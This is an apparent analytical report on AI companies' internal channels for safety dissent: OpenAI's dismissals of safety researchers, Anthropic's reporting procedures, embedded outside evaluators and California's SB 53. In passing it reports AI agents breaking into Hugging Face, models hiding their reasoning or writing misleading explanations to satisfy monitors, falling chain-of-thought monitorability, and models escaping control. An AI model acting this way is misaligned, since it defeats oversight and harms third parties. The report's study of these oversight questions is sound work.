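| Meaning of retaliation | No definition | Adverse action against people because they used the policy, or action meant to discourage people from raising concerns |
| What is not retaliation | Nothing listed | "Honest feedback or performance management" |

The wider definition of a safety concern is the most important change, because it covers an engineer who just thinks that OpenAI has set its danger threshold too high. Under the 2024 policy, her objection counted as a complaint about a business decision and went to the team in charge of the subject, which might well be the team she disagreed with. Under the 2026 policy, she needs only a reasonable belief that the concern needs more attention. Compliance can pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory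 Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The launch rules that followed the GPT-4o update did not include this route.

Compliance then determines only whether "the right decision makers" have acted on "sufficient information". If they have, Compliance can close the matter without judging whether the threshold is too high. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell an anonymous reporter when the review has ended, but does not promise anyone the reasons for the outcome. Compliance also has no deadline for answering before a launch.

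OpenAI argues that safety questions take a lot of context to judge, so staff are better off settling them in ordinary research and launch discussions. That is a fair argument against letting compliance officers overrule researchers. But the people in those discussions could still answer objections in writing, which the policy doesn't call for. As a result, an employee who reports that a model's safeguards are too weak has no date by which to expect an update, even though one who reports a false expense claim can normally expect an update within 30 days.

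The definition of retaliation is an improvement because it covers dismissal as well as cutting a person's responsibilities and deliberately isolating them, which is close to what the employees in Milliken's interviews feared. For some complaints, including retaliation, Compliance may also check on the person 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes. The exclusion for performance management is harder to apply, because the policy does not specify how to tell whether a bad review that follows an objection is honest or a punishment.

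The revision also removed some protections. The 2024 policy forbade staff to try to identify an anonymous reporter. The main text of the 2026 policy instead says that OpenAI cannot trace people who use the Integrity Line and will respect their anonymity, and an appendix gives employees in the European Union firmer guarantees. But OpenAI also lifted a restriction by dropping its request that employees not carry out their own investigations, which was awkward for people whose job is to investigate models.

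Two other passages of the 2026 policy became important in the autumn. One lists the use of "non-approved communication channels" and unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. The other says that employees may always report to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. The authorities it lists are public bodies such as regulators, Congress and California's attorney general, and do not include a private research group that OpenAI has invited to check its models.

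### The dismissals of 2026

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led its product policy team, in the month it published the revised policy. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the company had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the accusation absolutely false. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

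The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had made their views known before they joined. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including Wang and leaders from OpenAI, argued that developers should preserve their ability to read how AI models reason. Reasoning models write out their working in a "chain of thought" that people can check for dangerous intentions, and the three opposed designs that let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shares the worry but says the company has not gone far toward such designs. However, Understanding AI notes that OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-6 Astra reports a substantial fall in monitorability.

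*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, written by Wall Street Journal reporters and published in Hindustan Times, is the fullest account of what happened next. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that AI companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included Pachocki. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

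After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company brought in METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to investigate, and made Korbak the main technical contact for the investigation. He warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR took on Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

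Wang's most visible objection was to the speed of AI development. She signed a petition to slow it down, which had 394 signatories from OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* by Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI announced internally that it was investigating the leak. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. On the phones, the investigators found that some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear. Greenblatt denies being the source of any confidential information in the article.

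A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Journal broke the news on 1 October. OpenAI said then that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

Each of them says OpenAI gave a different reason. Korbak says the company told him he had lost its trust because of how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni says it told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says the only reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she says she later asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. She says she told the executive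 within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. All three say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

They published their letter on 8 October, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council. In it they denied being The Information's source. They said they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The letter made three recommendations:

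- OpenAI must keep its public commitment to embed outside safety auditors, and must not use the dismissals as a pretext for abandoning it.
- It must preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models.
- It must keep supporting open dialogue between its safety researchers and those elsewhere.

They also asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that the limits are clear.

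OpenAI replied the next day in a public statement, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. Its research leaders wrote that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the letter. They did not describe the breach. They said that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They were conciliatory about the recommendations, with which the company "strongly agreed", according to an internal memo.

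### What outsiders can establish

Neither side disputes that the researchers used Signal for work, or that Wang opened the email. OpenAI's policy had listed the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct since January. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not approved but was not the sole reason for the dismissals. She also said that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, which makes it harder to see what Wang did wrong.

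Much less is known about how OpenAI enforced the rule. The researchers say they kept to the working norms of the time, and Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. If many employees used Signal and OpenAI normally ignored it, the rule gave the company grounds to dismiss any of them. OpenAI's position would be much stronger if it had disciplined others for the same thing. The company presumably knows which is true, and if it enforced the rule consistently, publishing even a rough count of past disciplinary cases would support its position.

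The public also doesn't know what information the three supposedly mishandled, who received it, or whether OpenAI ever found The Information's source. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several violations, but it did not link the dismissals to METR. This statement is hard to reconcile with the reason Korbak says he heard. Without anything in writing, there is no way to tell whether OpenAI changed its explanation or Korbak misunderstood it.

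Some of the evidence favours OpenAI, which had put up with a great deal of dissent. While they still worked there, Balesni posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone, and Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad he was allowed to say so. Hundreds of other employees signed the petition. The company also had a real leak to investigate, on a subject that Korbak and Balesni worked on, and both were in touch with the man it suspected. Investigators would probably have questioned them whatever their opinions.

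On the other side, the company removed three of its most active internal critics at the same hour, weeks after a public argument over the issue they had been pressing. Aschenbrenner's account also describes a search through a critic's messages and a dispute over sharing material with outside researchers. The resemblance is weak evidence about 2026, because people who argue for outside scrutiny are more likely to talk to outsiders and so to break rules about doing so.

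Even if OpenAI is telling the truth about the violations, it could still have treated the researchers unfairly. An employer may find a real breach because it searched a critic's phone, or dismiss a critic for something that would get a more agreeable colleague only a warning. The January policy defines retaliation as adverse action taken "because" someone used the policy, and gives no guidance for cases where the company had two motives.

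### When colleagues cannot check the reason

Suppose a former colleague of the three researchers now thinks a release is dangerous. OpenAI has told her that nobody loses a job for raising concerns. But, as Understanding AI points out, a company that had retaliated would have strong incentives not to admit it. She would read much the same denial whether or not the dismissals were fair, so it can do little to change her mind. Even if she thinks retaliation is unlikely, she may decide that an objection that could well fail isn't worth even a small risk to her career.

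Dismissals can have a chilling effect even when they are entirely justified. Korbak says that former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and no published survey shows how common the fear is. But his claim is plausible, because the people with most reason to worry are other safety researchers who deal with outsiders as part of their work and can't tell which of their habits might count as a breach.

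OpenAI has respectable reasons for saying little. It says it generally keeps employment matters private, and in a case like Beiermeister's, a fuller explanation could expose the colleague she allegedly mistreated. Describing a leaked design would confirm the secret to competitors, and explaining how investigators traced a leak would help the next leaker avoid detection. Public accusations can also lead to a defamation suit, and anything OpenAI said about its treatment of safety staff could end up as evidence in its dispute with California. The state's attorney general subpoenaed the company in the week of the dismissals, and in November the state sued, alleging an "internal culture" that put growth and speed above safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

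Mowshowitz suggests on thezvi that Aschenbrenner's case may also have made OpenAI more cautious in this one, because OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong and looked worse when he repeated it in public.

These reasons are strongest against a public explanation. They are weaker against giving dismissed employees a written one, because the employees already know most of the facts, although a letter can leak or turn up in court. They hardly apply to a confidential review. A member of the Safety and Security Committee, or an outside lawyer bound to secrecy, could read the whole file, compare the case with how the company had treated others who did the same thing, and publish only a conclusion. Staff would have to trust the reviewer, and might not if the executives had picked that person. OpenAI's statement of 9 October mentions a thorough investigation but no independent review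 of its findings.

The law may not help the researchers much either. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, said OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI was more cautious about the early reports, in a post that Nolan quotes. He said Californian law protects employees who disclose wrongdoing to the government or inside their company, but he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. His argument applies better to OpenAI's version of events than to the researchers'. They deny sharing secrets and say the company punished them for arguments they made internally, which OpenAI promises to protect in its own policy. To show that, they would need evidence of the company's motive.

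### New rules for talking to outside assessors

OpenAI's work with METR had grown since the summer. For the first investigation, OpenAI gave two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit two days on site and later extended this to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that the team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work Greenblatt described as often wrong or overconfident. On 12 September Altman promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" in future.

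In late October OpenAI disclosed that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) says that OpenAI redacted nearly half of the report and that the researchers found many security holes in its infrastructure, while the Italian site Punto Informatico (2026) says that the weaknesses were in OpenAI's monitoring system. The figure of nearly half may be unreliable, because the same IT之家 article misstates OpenAI's account of the dismissals. It says that OpenAI denied Signal was a reason for them, but the company said only that it was not the sole reason.

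On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced longer arrangements with four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. The research groups Apollo Research and Transluce will examine whether models work against their developers and how well OpenAI tests for such problems. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers.

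The terms partly provide the clear rules the three researchers had asked for. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and they may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people.

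An approved employee is safer under these terms than Korbak was, because the company has said in advance that the contact is legitimate. The terms are much worse for someone who is not on the list and wants to tell an assessor that a safety test is misleading. She cannot do so in confidence, and the company will learn her name when she has most reason to hide it. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, also objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where a team's doubts about a model might first appear.

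Apollo faces another limit on what it can publish. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it may use information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI if staff say something mistaken, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true remark out of Apollo's reports by withholding confirmation when Apollo cannot verify it another way. Apollo may still say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

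OpenAI describes the arrangements as a first phase and says no standards for such work exist yet. Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. The assessors don't claim to have what Altman promised either. Transluce, whose six weeks on site were due to start in early December, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

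Transluce, however, has more direct access to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee than the company's own staff do. It can take disputes with the company about access or redactions directly to the committee, which will also receive its findings without redactions. Under the Raising Concerns Policy, an employee's safety concern reaches the committee only if Compliance or someone above it decides to send it there.

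## Anthropic's reporting policy and internal reviews

Anthropic has two written procedures that bring staff criticism to its board. Employees can report suspected breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and they can comment on its regular reports about catastrophic risk. But under the framework, employees have no right to an answer if they think Anthropic followed its rules and still made a dangerous decision. In autumn 2026, some Anthropic researchers made criticisms of that kind in public.

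### How staff report a breach

Anthropic published its policy on reporting breaches in December 2025. It was the second major AI company to publish such a policy, after OpenAI, and the first to do so without pressure from a regulator or a scandal, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

The company wrote the December version for employees and board members. Research partners and organisations that test its models also seemed able to use the channel, though AIWI wanted Anthropic to clarify the position of these groups and of contractors. People could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, who was in charge of carrying out the framework. Reports about the officer's own behaviour went to Anthropic's president instead.

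The officer and the chief executive together approve Anthropic's risk assessments and the release plans that follow from them, so an employee who believed that a release had broken the rules might have been complaining to one of the two people who had approved it. Sending the complaint to the president avoided that problem, but the president was still an executive.

Anthropic issued a revised policy internally in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. The company said the revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a possible breach. Asking informally should help someone who has noticed something odd but can't tell whether it breaks a rule, because she can find out without accusing a colleague. It is also easier for people who believe, as many of Detert and Edmondson's subjects did, that they shouldn't speak up without solid evidence.

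Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, lets staff choose who receives their reports. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. When a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must now be a board member. The policy has no similar rule for reports about the chief executive, who also approves releases and may well supervise the alternative executive.

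Anthropic must then investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, and keep a record of the report and its findings. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company rejected. This is a useful safeguard because an executive cannot keep a complaint from the board simply by finding it groundless. If the company confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and may also tell the public. But there is no fixed deadline for "promptly", and a quarterly update could easily come too late for an engineer who spots a problem five days before a launch.

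The framework commits Anthropic to protecting people from retaliation for reporting concerns. In the December policy, the company also said it considered internal reports of such concerns legally protected. AIWI could not tell which law this was based on. This matters because the company's opinion of the law would not give an employee who lost her job a case in court. Anonymity may protect her better, but only if many people could have written the report. If only three people ran the biology tests, a detailed complaint about those tests would probably identify its author.

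According to AIWI, the nonprofit National Whistleblower Center urges caution about internal channels in general, because 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, involved people who had first reported inside their company. That figure doesn't show how likely retaliation is for an employee who uses an internal channel, because most people report internally first whether or not anyone punishes them. AIWI puts the share who did so at 75% among successful cases at the commission in 2021.

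AIWI's main criticism is that the policy covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic said that other, unpublished policies dealt with violations of law and other misconduct. AIWI welcomed Anthropic's commitment to monitor how well the reporting system works through internal and external reviews, but it also wanted regular figures on reports and their outcomes.

### When nobody has broken a rule

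In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the framework and reported failures of the kind this channel can catch. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it attempt a problem several times and counting the best answer. An employee who noticed either problem could have pointed to a specific requirement the company had missed.

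Anthropic judged that all of these shortfalls posed minimal risk. It began to track the missing test methods, and it lengthened the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six because it thought the shorter deadline led to rushed work. The change may have been sensible, but an employee who thought more capable models needed more frequent testing could not have used the reporting channel to oppose it, because relaxing a rule through the proper procedure doesn't breach the rule.

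The same applies to much larger changes. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose revisions to the framework, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In February 2026 they replaced it with a new version. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the second part unilaterally. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic employee may reject that argument, as many people do, but she has no breach to report.

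The rewrite also made some breaches harder to identify. Earlier versions listed the safeguards a model needed at each level of capability. Anthropic found these lists too rigid for future models, and now asks whether a developer can make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. It calls the goals in its safety roadmap public goals rather than hard commitments. Some duties are still easy to check, such as publishing a risk report every three to six months and disclosing each redaction in the public version. But competent researchers can disagree about whether an argument is strong, so an investigator would have to take a side in a scientific dispute to uphold a report that an argument was too weak.

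In July 2026 Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, and the change shows how much can depend on such a dispute. One way to cross the threshold is for AI capabilities to advance at double the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. Under the clarification, a model does not cross it if the overall pace stays constant or slows, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasoned that in such a case the trend might well continue rather than speed up. An employee could reply that a lab already so dependent on AI for its research has reached the danger that the threshold was supposed to mark. The clarification prevents a false alarm if she is wrong, but if she is right it may have postponed some of Anthropic's obligations, because crossing the threshold makes outside review compulsory for any heavily redacted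 risk report. The reporting channel would not cover her objection, because it deals only with whether someone has crossed a line and she disputes where the line should be.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the framework's main procedures. By design, the review does not examine whether the resulting decisions were good.

### Staff comments on risk reports

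Individual researchers' judgement matters more as tests become less conclusive. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When a company relies on such judgement, disagreement among the people who know the model is evidence about the risk.

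The framework allows for such disagreement when Anthropic prepares risk reports, which describe what its models can do, which safeguards it has, how much risk remains and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The company's experts write a draft. Anthropic must then seek "comprehensive internal feedback" focused on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report and the comments and make the decision. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

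This comes closer to formal dissent than anything in OpenAI's published rules. A commenter doesn't need to claim that anyone broke a rule, and her criticism should reach the board even if the executives reject it, which OpenAI does not promise. Anthropic's board members can read the objection beside the decision and ask the executives to explain themselves.

But they usually do so after the decision. The exception is a report in which Anthropic relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add relatively little danger because competitors' models are dangerous anyway. The board and the Trust must approve such a report themselves. This exception is well chosen, because a company under competitive pressure could use that argument to justify almost any release.

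The procedure guarantees much less to the employees who comment. Nobody has to answer them, give reasons for rejecting their points or tell them what the board thought. Anthropic says only that it "may" use comments to improve the report. The framework also doesn't specify which employees the company must ask, so it might not ask those with the most serious doubts.

Timing is also a problem because Anthropic does not write a risk report for every release. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the rules on internal comments apply only to full reports. Internal models can get even less scrutiny before use. When Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. In the next full report, it must discuss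 how it decided to use the model and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Staff can comment on that discussion, but by then the company may have been using the model for months.

Employees also need to know enough to object. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share the complete risk report with all staff who held a regular security clearance. It now has to share the complete report with at least 200 employees, and the others with regular clearance get a minimally redacted version. Anthropic said some information was sensitive enough to justify tighter limits on sharing it with people who don't need it for their work, especially as the company was growing.

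Two hundred people is still a large readership for a company's most sensitive safety document, and probably large enough to include some who disagree with one another. But Anthropic acknowledges that the withheld information may be material to its risk assessment, so an employee outside the group could find the report convincing only because she can't see the part that would worry her. Anthropic expects employees inside the group to speak up if they think the public version omits too much for outside researchers to judge the risk. If the chief executive, the officer, the board or the Trust agrees, and the report covers a model above the research threshold, the company must get an outside review.

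### Coxon's resignation and the staff groups

Jacob Coxon had worked for three years on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 7 or 8 September 2026 (reports differ), he announced on social media that he was leaving Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He thought that Anthropic's staff had, but that they were caught in a race, which they justified by believing that no competitor would act as responsibly as they would.

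A channel for reporting breaches could not address Coxon's objection, which was to the company's basic strategy. In its published framework, Anthropic had explained the reasoning he rejected. He told an interviewer that his decision had been "mostly a gradual emotional thing" until something snapped, and that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July had added to his fears.

Two senior colleagues publicly supported parts of his account while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers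 had no reliable way to align such systems. He said more senior employees were more concerned.

These posts are good evidence that some Anthropic staff can criticise their employer openly. In the framework, Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. In late November Axios quoted another of Hubinger's September posts and still described him as the company's alignment lead. But he and Marks run teams and would be hard to replace, and their warnings were close to what their chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a few days later. A junior engineer who wants to stop a particular launch can't assume the company would treat her the same way.

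Other employees agreed with Coxon less publicly. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a republished New York Times article, quotes messages from a group chat among Anthropic workers. One wrote that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying", and another wrote that it was good he had taken the group chat public. These remarks suggest that Coxon's view was familiar inside the company before he left, though a few messages can't show how many people shared it.

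A dozen employees said similar conversations took place at OpenAI, Meta and Google, in office channels and encrypted chats and at private dinners. Six of them said some workers were urging executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Some joked about how many open letters and safety chats they had joined. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

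The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which started as a side project, wanted something more lasting than letters. It wants better safeguards and aims to help employees act together to "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the coalition two days after Coxon's post, based on the date The Irish Times gives for the post. She suggested that people thinking of resigning also consider how they could use their leverage by staying.

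Staff had good reason to organise across companies. Each company says it can't slow down alone, so an employee who persuades only her own executives may achieve little. A cross-company group can press all the companies at once, but it isn't represented at release meetings, and nobody has to record what its members say. Encrypted chats with outsiders are also risky for participants, as OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers that autumn showed. Coordination was also difficult for executives, who feared that an agreement among competitors to pause would break antitrust law.

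Altman responded that week by telling OpenAI staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay saying that companies "must slow the pace" of improving their models. Coxon's resignation and the reaction to it may have influenced the timing, but Amodei could hardly have formed that view in five days. Neither statement gave employees a new way to challenge a specific release.

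### What staff may tell METR

In the same essay, Amodei proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October, with METR, the nonprofit that had also investigated OpenAI's agents. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It would therefore show that material to evaluators and let them publish their evidence and conclusions.

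Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may dispute these publicly without revealing the redacted material, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA.

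Anthropic also encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research is more restrictive and lets the evaluators speak freely only with approved employees. An Anthropic researcher who thinks a safety test is misleading can reasonably treat talking to METR about it as part of her job.

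Encouragement does not guarantee confidentiality, however. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that AI developers allow private interviews with staff. A researcher who wants to keep her name from Anthropic might still hesitate to write to someone from a company laptop. METR can investigate what she tells it and publish a warning, but it cannot stop a release or make an executive answer her.

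Anthropic accepted these terms after some resistance. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because the companies feared losing trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Critics still doubt that evaluators can be fully independent when the companies choose them.

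METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, was done under the earlier terms. The reviewers had only the internal version of Anthropic's August report to work from, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during its checks, but readers had to rely on the company not to use those rights. Most of Anthropic's other evaluators still have less freedom than METR does now. SecureBio, a nonprofit that was reviewing the report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

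### The dispute over unreleased models

By November the argument had shifted to unreleased models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who said that some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors.

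Staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. A third proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and offer the public only products built on them. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety.

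The report drew on two dozen sources, a substantial number for a story about confidential work, but they were anonymous and some of the people describing the debate did not work at either company. The report does not count how many employees held each view. It shows that the disagreement went well beyond the few researchers who had criticised their companies under their own names.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*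 (2026) notes that the Axios story included no response from executives to the charge about profits.

Anthropic is right that an internal model can be dangerous, as the breach of Hugging Face showed. But its own procedures let staff comment formally on decisions about internal use only after the fact. If the company kept its strongest models to itself, those would be its most important deployment decisions, and an employee who opposed one would have to rely on informal argument, METR or the press.

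Going to the press now has financial consequences as well. Anthropic had become a public company that autumn, and on the day of the Axios report its shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time in premarket trading, though the report may not have contributed to the fall. Executives who answer to shareholders still have more reason than before to want such arguments kept inside the company. But Greg Casar, the member of Congress who had criticised OpenAI's dismissals, said the public deserved to hear from these employees directly.

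## What the law requires of internal channels

American employees usually work "at will", so an employer may dismiss or reassign them for any reason the law does not forbid. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a company's policy against retaliation creates no legally enforceable right unless it explicitly says that it does and the employment contract does not disclaim it. The constitutional right to free speech restrains governments, not private employers. An employee who is punished for objecting therefore depends on whistleblower and labour statutes, most of which protect people who report that somebody broke the law.

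That is a poor fit for most arguments about releases. Suppose an engineer believes her company should delay a model's release by a month. The company has broken no law and followed its safety framework. She posts her argument on a company-wide Slack channel, and a few weeks later her manager moves her to another project at the same pay. Whether she has a legal claim depends on where she works, what her job is and exactly what she wrote.

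### Whom and what California's SB 53 covers

SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some AI employees who warn of a danger, even if the danger is legal. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The ban on retaliation applies to all frontier developers, but only the large ones must run an anonymous reporting process.

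In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. Developers have trained many new models since, so the count is probably too low now.

The right to warn of a legal danger belongs to "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a model causing injury after its developer loses control of it, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that causes harm. The definition could be read to cover anyone who works on information security, or only the team responsible for catastrophic risks. The Institute for Law & AI thinks most people whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide.

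Contractors are outside the law, although AI companies often hire them to test models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the eligible group. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which defined employees more broadly and set a lower bar for what they could report, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

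A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. The statute defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

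- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Many serious objections fall outside this definition. The GPT-4o testers could not have relied on it, because flattery is not on the list and any harm would have reached users one at a time. Google's staff could not have used it against lawful military work, because the statute excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. It also does not cover a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however large. The Institute for Law & AI points out that New York's general whistleblower law can apply to a danger to even one person.

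The engineer is therefore unprotected if she wrote only that the model needs another month of testing. If she wrote that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen and that the safeguards failed in her tests, she may well have described a catastrophic risk. To be protected, she would also have to be a covered employee, which is likely if she ran the biology tests and unlikely if she designs the app's menus.

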